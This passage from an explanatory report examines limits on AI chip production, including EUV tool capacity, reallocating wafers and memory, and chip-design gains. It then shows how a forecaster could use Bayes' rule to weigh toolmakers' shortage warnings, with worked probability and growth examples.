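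| Europe 2031 | Upper bound used as a check | 370 GW in total by 2031 |
| Haubert | Input | Growth depends on new EUV tools |

These numbers are easy to confuse because Patel's 200 GW is a year's production, while Europe 2031's 370 GW is everything in use. The starting points also differ, since Europe 2031 counts about 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026 and Epoch AI counts a little over 10 GW of chips. Gigawatts are an unreliable measure of computing power. Amazon's 1.1 GW site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, but 1.1 GW would run Rubin chips equivalent to nearly 2 million H100s.

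A single AI company can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share, so none of these limits applies to it directly. OpenAI expects to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI.

### Ways round a tool limit

Chipmakers can get more output from the tools they have. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above their official capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other fabs. Lam sells a light-sensitive coating process that needs 10% less EUV exposure. This would let an EUV tool process 11% more wafers an hour if exposure took up all its time, but the actual gain is smaller because the tool also spends time moving and aligning wafers. Patel left such improvements out of his 200 GW ceiling for simplicity. If EUV tools became 20% faster by 2030, the ceiling would rise to 240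 GW.

Chipmakers can also shift wafers from other products to AI chips. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output, but more than 90% of its CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. That left plenty of logic capacity to reallocate, so packaging and memory were more likely to limit AI chip production that year. TSMC had already been moving in this direction. Between 2020 and 2025, smartphones fell from 46% to 29% of its revenue, while high-performance computing rose from 36% to 58%, according to SemiAnalysis.

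Shifting wafers from other products to AI helps only until AI has nearly all of them. Moving a quarter of 2026's smartphone wafers to AI would provide about 2 GW of Rubin chips, and moving all of them would provide about 8 GW. If AI already uses 86% of 3-nanometre output in 2027, taking the rest would increase AI's supply by only 16%.

Memory is harder to reallocate. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in shipments of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for high-bandwidth memory. But each bit of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, so converting the freed capacity would meet only 20% to 27% of that demand.

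Better chip designs could matter more, because their gains build on one another. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference came from improvements such as faster memory and faster links between chips. According to Patel, Nvidia's Blackwell chips performed about 20 times as well as the older Hopper chips when running two large Chinese models at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second, although TSMC makes both on essentially the same process. An accurate wafer forecast can therefore still badly underestimate how much useful work AI chips will do.

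Older fabs could also make AI chips without EUV tools. Patel thinks this might happen if AI companies become desperate enough, but he doubts it would work well. Older processes fit less computing onto each chip, so a model has to run across more chips, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one.

### Updating on new evidence

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to decide how much a new piece of evidence should change the chance that tools will limit AI chip output. Suppose the chance of a tool limit within two years starts at 30%. A toolmaker then says its capacity won't meet demand. The forecaster thinks a toolmaker would say this 70% of the time if a limit were coming and 20% of the time if not. The new probability is

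(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 ÷ 0.35 = 60%

The 20% is a guess, because the industry has had too few shortages to measure it. It allows for toolmakers that benefit from talk of scarcity and for customers that exaggerate their needs. If toolmakers would make such statements 35% of the time when no limit was coming, the new probability would be only 46%. With the original numbers, the probability would fall from 30% to 14% if a toolmaker had the chance to warn of a shortage and didn't.

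Toolmakers' warnings aren't independent, because they are based on much the same customers' plans. Repeating the calculation when a second toolmaker gives the same warning would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

Suppose customers' combined plans exceed planned tool output in 72% of cases where a limit is coming and 17% of cases where it isn't. Each toolmaker sees those plans and warns of a shortage 95% of the time when they exceed its planned output and 5% of the time when they don't. One warning then has the same effect as before, but further warnings add little.

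| Toolmakers giving the same warning | Probability if treated as independent | Probability if based on the same plans |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 60% |
| Two | 84% | 65% |
| Three | 95% | 65% |

After the first warning of a tool shortage, a forecaster is nearly sure what customers are planning, and more warnings can't show whether those plans are realistic. Evidence that doesn't depend on the plans is more useful, such as finished fabs standing empty for lack of tools, half-built tools piling up at toolmakers, and large chipmakers paying nonrefundable deposits. Orders at parts suppliers are only partly independent of the plans, because toolmakers place those orders after seeing them.

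How much a warning should change a forecast also depends on its wording and the period it covers. ASML's October statement covered 2027 and 2028, so it is directly relevant to a two-year forecast. Lam's warning about parts that month was partly about the next quarter. Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, said that without supply problems the company's revenue forecast would have been "a little bit higher". An analyst suggested a difference of $300 million to $400 million, or 3% to 5% of the forecast, but Bettinger didn't confirm it. Archer expected to catch up "very shortly". A forecaster should therefore raise the probability of a two-year limit much less after Lam's comments than after ASML's.

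Even a large change in the estimated chance that a tool shortage limits growth may have only a modest effect on the forecast. Suppose annual sales of AI computing power would grow 2.5-fold each year without a tool limit, from the equivalent of 22.5 million H100s in 2026 to about 140 million in 2028, but would only double each year with one, reaching 90 million. With a 30% chance of a limit, the average forecast for 2028 is 125 million. With a 60% chance, it is 110 million, or 12% lower.
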